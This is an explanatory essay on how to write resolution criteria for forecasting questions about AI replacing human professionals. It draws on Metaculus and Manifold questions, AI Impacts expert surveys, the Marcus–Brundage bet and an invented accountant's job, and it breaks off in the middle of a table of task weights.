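# How to write resolution criteria for forecasts that AI can substitute for a human professional

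## What has to be settled before "AI substitutes for a professional" can be judged?

A forecasting question is a question about the future that someone puts to forecasters or traders and promises to settle at a stated time. Its resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine which answer counts as correct. The resolver, who applies those conditions and declares the answer, can be a person, a panel, a website's staff or an automatic procedure. People write such questions about elections, epidemics, wars and artificial intelligence, including whether AI will replace lawyers, engineers, accountants or scientists.

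Most of the work in judging a claim like "AI will replace accountants by 2030" is operationalizing it, which means replacing the vague claim with conditions that somebody can observe. Otherwise, the person who made the claim could say in 2030 that it came true, and a sceptic could look at the same evidence and say it didn't.

### Platforms, resolvers and annulment

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract that fixes what forecasters are predicting and how the site will score them. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, and they follow the written criteria whenever they can. A question's background notes don't count toward its resolution.

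Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money. Traders buy and sell YES and NO shares, and the price of a YES share can be read as a probability. The user who creates a market normally writes its criteria and resolves it, so the resolver may be an enthusiast with firm views on the question. Real-money markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket use the same kind of share but have formal contract rules, and a trader who loses on a technicality there has a financial reason to dispute the wording.

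When no answer fits, a question can be annulled, which means it is cancelled without an answer and no forecast on it earns a score. Metaculus administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when they can't establish what happened, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Forecasters get no score in either case. In the site's worked example, a forecaster who holds 80% through all five days of a question that resolves Yes earns a baseline score of about 70 points, which she would not have received if the question had been annulled. On Manifold, a cancelled market returns the traders' stakes. Real-money markets may also refund stakes, or they may split the payout, as Polymarket has done by settling some unclear markets at fifty cents a share.

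The possibility of annulment also distorts forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a clean success, 50% to a clean failure, and 20% to a messy success, in which the system does the job with some human help that the criteria don't mention. She expects the resolver to annul the question in the messy case. Under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, her best entry is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50), or 37.5%, because only outcomes that produce a score can affect her result. But she thinks there is a 50% chance of some kind of success, so anyone who reads 37.5% as her view of the technology has misread her. This matters a good deal for questions about AI because messy successes are not unusual in this field.

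### Five claims in one word

"Substitutes" can carry at least five claims, and a question writer has to pick one before anything else gets decided:

1. AI matches the worker on single tasks.
2. AI does the whole job without supervision.
3. An employer would rather pay for the AI than for the worker.
4. Employers have actually switched.
5. Employment in the occupation has fallen.

These don't form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. For example, suppose an invented accountant, Dana Whitlock, earns £50,000 a year at a thirty-person firm in Leeds and prepares the annual accounts of small companies. We can go through the list for Dana's job as of a fixed date, 1 March in some coming year.

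AI matches the accountant on single tasks. Given a tidy ledger, a current model drafts the accounts as accurately as she does, and partners who compare the drafts blind can't tell which is hers.

The AI does not do Whitlock's whole job unsupervised. When the firm let it complete a year-end alone, it produced well-presented accounts for a builder, but they were missing a third of his invoices, which he had left in a van. Whitlock would have rung him to ask for them, because he does this every year.

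The ladder fails at this test, because the accountant's employer would rather pay for the AI even though its work is worse than hers. The system costs a twentieth of her salary. One partner has to spend half a day per client checking its work, which catches most of the missing invoices, and the firm still comes out well ahead financially.

The firm has not switched, because its professional insurance requires a qualified human preparer until the policy comes up for renewal. Its competitors' policies do too.

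The question "Has employment of accountants fallen?" can resolve Yes even if AI had no part in the fall. Suppose employment is down 6% since the previous March because the government simplified the filing rules for small companies, which eliminated much of the work.

The answers on that day are yes, no, yes, no and yes. Someone who had forecast in general terms that AI would substitute for accountants could claim to be right on three questions and would have to admit being wrong on two, and one of the three would be right only by an accident of tax administration. The answers can also change. A year later the insurers relent, the firm switches, and accounts become so cheap that sole traders who never bought them start to. The number of accountants then rises even though employers have switched.

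Some forecasters already separate whether AI can do a job from whether it is doing that job. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. It separately forecasts the "diffusion gap", the further time until AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. These medians put the two events about a decade apart, so if a question doesn't specify which event it means, forecasters won't know which date to estimate.

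*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) also separates what AI can do from its effect on jobs. It asked US adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic how much of their own current work AI will be able to do by 2030, and also asked them about unemployment. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work by then, against 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The survey measures only expectations, and it was run by a company with a stake in the answer. It does suggest that people assume a certain amount of job loss for a given level of AI capability, and that they will apply this assumption, without stating it, to any question that doesn't separate "could do my job" from "people will lose jobs".

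### Every task, every occupation

The best evidence of how much the wording matters comes from a long-running survey by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. AI Impacts has been asking researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will outperform people across the board. It has used two definitions of that milestone, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) sets out both in full.

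High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Under both definitions, respondents should ignore any part of the work that gives a human an intrinsic advantage, such as being acceptable as a juror, and should "Think feasibility, not adoption". The glossary on AI Impacts' wiki also defines FAOL by feasibility, as whether machines "could be built" to carry out the work.

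Both wordings, then, are about doing the whole job, with a cost condition on top. Neither is about employers switching or jobs disappearing. And if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over. The forecasts nonetheless come out like this:

| Answers from | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
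| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row is from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the edition AI Impacts published in September 2026. Its dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Portfolio also reports that the response rate was 10% and that the survey team suspects the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies. The answers were about twenty months old on publication. The gap had narrowed but was still 56 years.

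Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fits a smooth distribution to each respondent's three points, then averages the distributions to get the dates in the table. Summarizing the answers differently changes the dates but doesn't close the gap. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first edition, the median respondent gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 100 years, somewhat sooner than the 2138 that the averaged distribution implies.

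The 2138 date appears in the description of a tiny Manifold market, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance...*, which asks whether the survey's next date for FAOL will be later than 2080. A result of 2098 satisfies that condition. The market's creator says the two milestones arguably mean roughly the same thing. The market stood at 69% in a copy from December 2025, a year after the researchers answered the survey and nine months before their answers were published.

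Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the two dates are so far apart, but they offer possible explanations. Only the HLMI question opens with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question comes after respondents have considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and have named an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may make full automation look harder. Respondents may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may take FAOL to require adoption, despite the instruction not to.

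*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), provides some support for that last explanation. It describes the FAOL estimate as one that requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the definition explicitly excludes deployment. Language models drafted most of the text, and the misreading remained after human researchers checked and revised it. If people who write professionally about definitions of advanced AI can read adoption into the phrase "full automation of labor", a busy conference author answering a questionnaire can too.

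*AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 edition, objects more bluntly that the two dates together describe a world in which AI does AI research better and more cheaply than people for a couple of human generations while everything stays fairly normal. This is a good objection to anyone who quotes both figures as what experts believe. It has less force against the respondents, because the survey team put different versions of a question to different random subsets of people, with 1,714 answering on HLMI and 774 on FAOL, so probably few individuals gave both dates.

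*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) instead merges the two sets of answers into a single estimate, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is reasonable if the two questions describe the same event and the answers differ only because of the phrasing. It is much less reasonable if half the respondents were predicting when AI will have a capability and the other half when the labour market will change, because the merged estimate then doesn't give a date for either.

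Phrasing changes the answers even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to give years for set probabilities and others to give probabilities for set years. For the same HLMI definition, the year with a 50% chance was 17 years away in one group and 34 in the other. The probability level matters too. The 10% dates for HLMI and FAOL were 2027 and 2037, only a decade apart, so most of the disagreement is about how long the final stage takes.

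Excluding adoption in the criteria is not enough if the headline makes readers think of people losing their jobs. It's safer to ask two questions side by side, one about feasibility and one about adoption, so that forecasters who want to express a view about adoption can do so in the second.

A forecast also needs a criterion that someone can check, which the survey didn't need because nobody was going to resolve its questions. For individual tasks, AI Impacts counted something as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year, should it choose to. Researchers can sensibly give an opinion on that, but a resolver can't look it up if no lab chooses to try.

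### The drop-in remote worker

A more concrete picture now dominates the argument about AI and office work. In her 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a "virtual professional", meaning a program that can do roughly any economically valuable work an educated person could do on a computer with internet access. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His version joins a company much as a new hire would, going through onboarding, messaging colleagues and using the firm's ordinary software, and it can work independently for weeks to finish a project.

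Each part of the phrase specifies something that HLMI and FAOL leave vague. "Remote" excludes physical work, which is one suspected cause of the gap between the surveys' two dates. "Worker" implies doing the whole job with the supervision a human colleague would get. Whitlock has a manager, so this standard is easier to meet than one that allows no supervision.

"Drop-in" is the unusual part because it depends on how much work the employer has to do, as well as on what the system can do. Suppose Whitlock's firm has to spend eight months rebuilding its client records before an AI can prepare a single set of accounts, after which it does everything she did. That system has replaced her, but it was not drop-in. The difference mattered to Aschenbrenner because he expected companies to put off the tedious work of integrating weaker models, then adopt quickly once a system needed no such work.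 On that view, drop-in systems make adoption sudden, so a question about AI that works only after a long integration would miss the event he had in mind.

Aschenbrenner's idea of an AI remote worker is still underspecified as a forecast target, although traders on Manifold have bet on it. It doesn't specify how much onboarding is ordinary, whether the system has to manage every remote job, most of them or only one, or whether it stands in for the median hire or a good one. Settling the last point requires a reference professional, the human worker against whom the AI is compared, with occupation, experience and skill spelled out.

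### How a question fails

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test that they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether its criteria came true. "Will AI replace accountants by 2030?" fails because she would still have to ask which of several things you meant by "replace". When a theme can't pass as a single question, the guidelines recommend breaking it into several specific propositions. For example, they break the decline of the United States as a world power into separate questions about GDP rankings, reserve currencies and public debt.

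Passing takes more than picking a meaning, and questions about AI tend to go wrong in a few recognisable ways.

The most obvious problem is ambiguity. If a term has more than one reasonable reading, careful forecasters end up predicting different things. For example, "without supervision" might forbid a partner from reading the finished accounts, or only from helping with them. Metaculus considers this unfair because one of two diligent readers will get a bad score through no fault of their own. It also makes the combined forecast less useful.

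Criteria can also be underspecified, which means they don't cover what happens, even if every word is clear. Suppose a question resolves YES if a peer-reviewed study finds that AI prepares company accounts more accurately than qualified accountants. A study then finds that AI is more accurate for sole traders but less accurate for groups of companies with foreign subsidiaries. The resolver has no rule for this mixed result and may be tempted to annul the question.

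A question can also resolve exactly as written and get the wrong answer. A false YES is a resolution that follows the rules, or the resolver's ruling, while the claim behind the question is untrue; a false NO is the reverse. Suppose the criteria require a firm to go from at least a hundred accountants to none while using AI for its accounts. If a firm goes bankrupt and dismisses everyone, and the administrators close the books with an AI tool, the question resolves to a false YES. If there is no such bankruptcy, but forty large firms hand all their accounting to AI and each keeps one human to sign the documents, the question resolves to a false NO because none of them reaches zero.

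If E is the event that people care about and Y is a YES resolution, the writer wants P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) both close to 1. Tightening the criteria to raise one usually lowers the other. For example, requiring that a firm have zero accountants excludes firms that have only trimmed their staff, but it also excludes firms that have replaced nearly all their accountants with AI.

A question can avoid these problems and still measure the wrong thing if its outcome depends mostly on something other than what AI systems can do. A forecaster asked whether a company will file accounts that only an AI has signed mainly has to predict when the legislature will allow it. If she is asked whether an AI will pass a particular accountancy test that nobody has much interest in running, she mainly has to predict whether anyone will run it.

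A threshold of "all" also causes trouble, because the date then depends on the last task or occupation to be automated, which may come last for uninteresting reasons. This could partly explain why the FAOL dates are so late, since respondents had just named a job they thought would resist automation. A question with a 90% threshold is closer to what most people want to know.

The evidence a question requires can also bias it towards one answer. Metaculus warns about questions where one answer needs so much proof that the other wins by default, and about questions with no clear way to resolve No. Questions about substitution are prone to the first problem. Firms seldom publish which work they have moved to software, so requiring public proof biases the question towards No, whatever the firms are doing.

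The question writer may also not know that the event has already happened. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook already had one when the question opened, which the writer hadn't known, and the administrators resolved the question as Ambiguous. Because AI changes quickly, it is worth spending an afternoon checking whether the event has already happened.

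Most of these errors can be avoided with patience, but careful definitions take time, and for years each group that wrote AI questions worked out its own from scratch. Parallel's *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) offered standard definitions of terms that recur in AI questions, free for anyone to reuse, so that the work one writer put into a difficult edge case would help the next. A writer would tag a question with the dictionary's version number, and every term in the question would then have the meaning recorded in that version. Later editions could improve a definition without changing the meaning of earlier questions.

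The Dictionary counts a job as "automatable" once a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee at up to 10,000 times that employee's cost. AI Impacts' definitions, HLMI and FAOL, require the machine to be cheaper than the human. A system that did Whitlock's job for £500 million a year would make it automatable in the Dictionary's sense but would not meet AI Impacts' definitions. A version tag lets a reader find out which sense the writer meant, but it doesn't resolve ambiguity within the entry. The entry for "automatable" also has a clause about six months of training or less, and the wording doesn't make clear whether the employee or the machine gets the six months.

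The latest release Parallel lists is version 0.3.0, and the copyright notice is dated 2019, so the Dictionary does not seem to have become the living standard its makers hoped for. Writers of AI questions still mostly write their own definitions of "automate" and "replace" for each question.

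## Which abilities should the criteria list, and compared with whom?

If a question covers only whether AI can do Dana Whitlock's job, and not whether her firm would let it, the writer still has to say what the job consists of. Some writers give a few example tasks and trust the resolver to generalise. Others list tests and require a system to pass them all. A few cover every task of a certain kind and invite the public to find one that AI can't do.

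### Example tasks

Manifold's *AI for AI 2* (2024) is a market on when AI will be able to do "senior-level" machine-learning engineering, the work of building and running the systems that train AI models. Its creator gives six example tasks:

- implement, test and benchmark a research paper, with nothing to go on except the paper
- optimise a model's training or its everyday running for particular hardware
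- write, test and debug code that runs across many machines
- build, test and profile the infrastructure for training a model on a given set of machines
- do basic operations work, such as setting up the software that manages a cluster
- suggest small changes to existing algorithms and carry them out

The creator expects a qualifying system to do almost any technical task in the field, so the six listed tasks are only examples. Unlike with a fixed list, developers can't qualify by training a system to pass six known tests, and one badly chosen example doesn't ruin the question. But traders have to guess how the creator will generalise from the examples. A system might handle all six tasks but fail to work out why a training run collapsed after two good weeks. Most engineers would call that part of the job, although it isn't among the examples.

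The market covers the job as senior engineers did it in 2024, even if the job later changes. Few question writers think to fix the date, but it is a good choice. As AI takes over tasks, the people who used to do them move on to other work, so a question about the current job would keep shifting to tasks AI can't yet do. With the date fixed, the market can resolve YES even if every engineer is still employed. However, a resolver in 2029 has to remember what the job was like in 2024, so it would help to save a few job advertisements with the question.

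The market counts only the technical part of the job, not presentations or long scientific reports. The system must also have the tools to do the work itself instead of talking somebody else through it. Limiting the question to technical work makes the market easier to judge, but a YES would support a narrower claim than "AI can replace a senior engineer", because senior engineers also argue about which projects are worth doing.

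Only four people had traded in the market by April 2026, so its price of 50% for the start of 2027 means very little. The options for the start of 2025 and of 2026 were still unresolved. The creator also made a small wording mistake by writing that all the options, which are cumulative, would resolve YES if the event happened tomorrow. Taken literally, that includes "Later than that/never".

Scoring example tasks is harder than it looks, even for the person who chose them. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (January 2026) listed ten tasks, an easier and a harder one in each of five fields, and gave AI an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each harder one. By mid-August, AI systems had clearly managed two of the ten: playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical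 Olympiad.

A forecast about organizing a child's birthday party was harder to resolve. The AI had to agree a date, keep track of replies, and order food and a cake for about twenty guests within a budget. AI already seemed able to do each part, but nobody had documented an AI doing the whole task, and the two AI models that helped with the scoring disagreed about whether it had happened. A forecast about writing a publishable mathematics paper was ambiguous because the forecaster had been thinking mostly about the mathematics. AI agents had proved new results, but several people doubted that the agents could write them up well enough.

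The author also notes that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too. I expect most task lists to share this bias, because whoever reduces a task to a bullet point has already decided what the result should look like, and that decision is often a substantial part of the work.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a way to correct for it. A researcher there picked tasks that mattered in his own job and that he expected to be hard for AI, including some that need long-term planning or taste. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one and judged the results by whether he would use them in practice.

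### Lists that a system must pass in full

Metaculus has two much-quoted questions of this kind. The older is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), named here by its author's username. It requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a human and a machine and try to tell them apart, of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal
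- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to see what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The Loebner condition is untestable as written because the contest no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 finals, which had four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one bot and one human for 25 minutes. A bot that fooled half the judges would have won silver. The organisers held one more contest in 2019, without judges, and then stopped. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved Ambiguous. For the "weakly general" question, Metaculus administrators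 have said they will look for an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. That is a sensible substitute, but forecasters still have to guess which test will qualify.

The Winograd and SAT conditions both became easy. Researchers designed Winograd schemas so that a program couldn't solve them with statistics from large collections of text, but OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistical methods did far better than anyone anticipated. One wording of the SAT condition allowed no more than nine SAT exams in the training data, which outsiders can't check unless the developer tells them what the system trained on.

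In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, claimed that only the Atari game was left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single system to pass them all. A newer model could probably pass both written tests, though the Turing test claim is more doubtful. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* reports that in the best-known experiment, people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of exchanges. However, a trader on Manifold's *AGI When* pointed out that the test lasted only five minutes.

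The Atari condition may be open mainly because nobody has bothered to make a qualifying attempt. According to Planned Obsolescence, general-purpose models finished two Pokémon games in 2026, which are long and also reward exploration.

The newer Metaculus question drops "weakly" and is much more demanding. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its conditions in an older wording. One system must:

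- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, given instructions written for humans and suitable robot hardware
- answer exam questions from many fields, with at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average
- solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a set called APPS at the first attempt

At least some humans must be able to do each of these, which is a very different standard from the older question's typical graduate. The system also has to be "unified", so developers can't meet the conditions by bundling four specialised programs together. It should be able, for example, to report on its progress while it builds the car.

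The Ferrari requirement is irrelevant to office work. If robotics turns out to be the slowest part, the forecast date for "general AI" will depend on when robot hands are good enough. The exam condition has also changed since the question opened. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves the February 2026 wording, which requires the 90% average but no longer sets a minimum for each subject. Under that wording, a system could score 30% in professional accounting, one of the exam's 57 subjects, and still pass by averaging 91.1% in the other 56.

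The programming condition may be becoming outdated. Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark introductory problems* (2022), a question on the easier problems in the same set, was due to resolve at the end of 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026. This is probably because developers now report results on newer tests instead.

The "general" question can resolve without a demonstration, either through a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system meets the conditions or through a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he picks.

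In mid-2026 Metaculus listed both questions as open, with median dates of 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. In February the median for the general system was April 2033. Some people doubt that the list of abilities for the general system is hard enough. In April 2026, seven traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* put a 76% chance on the market's creator not being comfortable calling the system that resolves the question AGI, or artificial general intelligence.

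### Eight out of ten

Criteria can require only some of the abilities they list. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks in December 2024 and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

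Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks: follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn the basics of a new video game within minutes or hours. Two tasks need expertise. These are writing persuasive legal briefs with no made-up cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The remaining four are at the limit of what people can do. They are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

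Brundage can miss two tasks and still win. If AI manages the six easier tasks and the translation of proofs, he needs only one of the other three, so the bet may well depend on whether the judges call some book, screenplay or discovery prize-calibre, the least precise wording on the list. Marcus and Brundage later amended two of the more tractable items. Obituaries must now match the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*. After outside criticism, they also made the proof task easier by limiting it to proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or traceable to them with a limited amount of extra reading. To pass, the AI has to translate 20 such papers out of 20.

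The judges have to decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for which the bet gives the example of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task therefore doesn't fail just because no company had a reason to attempt it. This gives a resolver more guidance than AI Impacts' definition of feasibility did, although someone may still have to provide the $1 million to test a task.

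The bet is open until the end of 2027. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor, a blogger who is not one of the bet's judges, concluded in *2025 in AI predictions* that Marcus was correct, crediting AI with perhaps the reading task. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

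### The arithmetic of a list

Suppose a question lists ten abilities, and a forecaster gives each a 90% chance of arriving by the deadline. If the abilities are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If they would arrive together or not at all, because they depend on the same advance, the chance is 90%. She can't tell which figure to use from her ten separate estimates.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Say there is an 80% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each ability has a 98% chance, and a 20% chance that it is slow, in which case each has a 58% chance. Each ability still has a 90% chance overall, since 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.9. The chance of all ten is now 0.8 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.58¹⁰, or about 65%. Lowering the requirement to eight out of ten makes the result depend much less on how the abilities are linked:

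| Relation between the abilities | Chance of all ten | Chance of at least eight |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 93% |
| Partly linked, as above | 65% | 83% |
| Stand or fall together | 90% | 90% |

A forecast on a full list therefore depends on both how capable the forecaster expects AI to be and how unevenly they expect its abilities to arrive. Two forecasters who give each item the same probability can still differ by 55 percentage points on the probability that AI meets the full list.

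A long list of milestones favors the side betting on fast progress when only a few of them need to occur. In a bet described in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, two researchers who expected slow progress offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur by January 2026. If a list had ten independent milestones, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of two or more occurring would be 26%.

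For a profession, it makes sense to treat some abilities as essential and let the AI fail one or two of the others. An accountant who gets the tax wrong can't make up for it with well-written letters, so requiring any eight abilities out of ten would be wrong for Whitlock's job. But an AI that is bad at formatting slides could still replace her.

### Every task

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, published predictions that he thought were each more likely than not to come true by the end of 2025. One, as worded in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, was that neural networks would "beat any human on any computer task" that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. He said his own estimate for most of the predictions was closer to two years, but he chose a later date because other people would apply different standards.

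The forecaster Peter Wildeford turned this into the Manifold market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*. He would ask for counterexamples in January 2026, judge them himself and allow 48 hours of discussion before resolving, and he promised not to trade. Manifold users would count as typical white-collar workers unless they had a skill that he wouldn't expect more than 10% of them to have.

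Traders soon began asking what would count. One had just spent five or ten minutes adding an auto-save feature to a table in his company's software, and claimed that no current model could have done it without knowing the codebase. Wildeford agreed that this task would count, as would scheduling a meeting by email and finding data on mortality by age in Cambodia. He excluded a video call in which the AI pretends to be the worker, because it involves faking a human identity. Another trader asked whether the AI should get the same instructions as a human or whether someone could spend months preparing prompts for each family of tasks. The choice makes a large difference to the answer, but the criteria don't specify it.

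The price on Manifold fell from 25% in January 2025 to 14% by August. The market resolved NO on 17 January 2026. Wildeford does not appear to have published which counterexample decided it. One trader who was waiting for the resolution wrote that the outcome didn't feel close.

We can't learn much from that NO. Suppose an AI can do 99% of all ten-minute tasks, and the public proposes 500 of them at random. The chance that it can do every one is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. People looking for failures will find more of them than random selection would, so the market would probably resolve NO whether the AI fails at 1% of tasks or half of them. A trader made a similar point in Manifold's comments, citing a set of tasks of 4 to 15 minutes on which leading models in 2024 succeeded about half the time. He noted that this was average performance, whereas the market depended on the worst case.

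The prediction also uses two different human standards. Tasks are eligible based on what a typical worker can do, but the AI then has to beat any human at them. On Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*, a second market on the same prediction, a commenter gave the example of guessing the US president's current location. Anyone can type a guess in under ten minutes, but no AI will beat the president at this task. Others argued over whether a typical worker "can" make a pivot table in Excel if most workers never do. The title of Wildeford's market sets a lower standard than the prediction, since being better than typical workers is much easier than beating everyone.

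Manifold's *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve* reverses the claim and resolves YES if people know of at least one such task that no leading language model can do by the end of 2026. This fits the evidence better because a single example can prove it. A claim about "every task" is false if there is even one exception, so a question writer who wants to learn about an occupation should set a percentage of tasks and say how the resolver will draw the sample.

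### Choosing the reference professional

Forecasters name very different people as the standard. In the predictions that Taylor collected, the programmer Victor Taelin compares AI with himself. The scenario *AI 2027* uses the best engineer at the leading AI company, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses a competent general manager with a week to do a small company's taxes. On Manifold, the machine-learning market's creator sets the standard above the engineers he or she knows at ordinary start-ups and below those he or she knows at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Nobody else could apply that standard, even if it is clear to the creator.

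A percentile is easier to share. With "Better than the median accountant with five to ten years' experience preparing accounts for small UK companies", a resolver knows which group to recruit from for a comparison. The median suits a claim about substitution, because an employer hiring on the open market will usually get someone nearer the middle than the top. A writer asking whether AI will advance a field may prefer the top 1%, because a few people are responsible for much of its progress.

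Seniority changes the tasks as well as the standard. A trainee in Whitlock's firm enters invoices and reconciles bank statements, while a senior accountant deals with a client who has mixed his own money with the company's. A system could outperform every trainee at trainee work and still be of little use for the senior job, so the criteria need separate task lists for "entry-level" and "senior".

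The criteria should also specify whether the human can use AI. An accountant with access to the same AI can submit its draft unchanged, so her work will be worse than the AI's only if her changes make it worse. The comparison then becomes whether she adds enough to justify her salary, which is what an employer would care about. But a claim that AI "matches an accountant" usually means an accountant working without AI, and the two versions of the claim could come true years apart. Defining the job as it was in 2024 doesn't settle which version is meant, because many engineers already used AI to write code that year.

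### Help, cost and speed

Daniel Reeves, a Manifold user who writes a newsletter on AGI, opened a market on the site for the year in which AI reaches human-level intelligence. He told people not to trade yet and asked them to find flaws in his definition. He based the definition on the drop-in remote worker to avoid a YES on a technicality.

Reeves rules out a system that is both slower and more expensive than a human. A system that is only slower, or only more expensive, can still qualify if it is good enough on the other measure, but he doesn't specify the trade-off. His test is whether it commonly makes sense to use the artificial worker instead of hiring a person. He later suggested asking whether bosses hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI, or whether the only remaining reasons to hire humans are physical skills, law and public relations. He proposed a median college-educated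 native speaker from a rich country as the reference worker, because employers might come to prefer AI over the cheapest and least skilled workers first.

One participant posted a much more detailed draft by the AI model Claude 3.7. Its six conditions included the ability to take part in meetings, ask clarifying questions and use ordinary workplace software. The system would have to complete at least 90% of assigned tasks, across at least three kinds of knowledge work, with no more supervision than an average human in the same role. Reeves preferred something shorter, but the clause on supervision is worth keeping because Whitlock also works under a manager.

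The cost of the AI also has to include supervision. The AI in Whitlock's firm costs a twentieth of her £50,000 salary, or £2,500 a year. Suppose she has 60 clients and a partner's time costs £600 a day. If a partner spends half a day per client checking the AI's work, that adds 30 days, or £18,000, for a total of £20,500. If the checking took a day and a half per client, it would cost £54,000, and the firm would be better off with Whitlock. Under a criterion that counts only the price of running the AI, both cases would resolve the same way.

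Setting up the system is another form of help. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring to each task, because people need to have seen a screenplay before they can write a good one, but they exclude systems built entirely for a single task. For an occupation, a fair rule would allow the AI the documents and training a new employee would get, plus a stated number of hours of technical work.

### Taking the list from O*NET

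A writer can take the tasks from O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes about 900 occupations. It lists tasks for each occupation, typically around twenty, such as preparing or examining financial statements to check that they are accurate and follow the standards. Workers and occupational experts say whether each task is relevant to the job, how important it is from 1 to 5, and how often they do it. O*NET counts a task as "core" if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more.

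These ratings let a writer replace "most of the job" with a number, but the number depends on the weights. Here is an invented version of Whitlock's job with five tasks:

| Task | Importance (1–5) | Share of her hours | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and reconcile transactions | 3 | 40% | Yes |
| Draft year-end accounts | 4 | 25% | Yes |
| Calculate the tax due | 4 | 15% | Yes |
| Obtain missing records from clients | 5 | 12% | No |
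| Advise clients on problems in the accounts | 5 | 8% | No |

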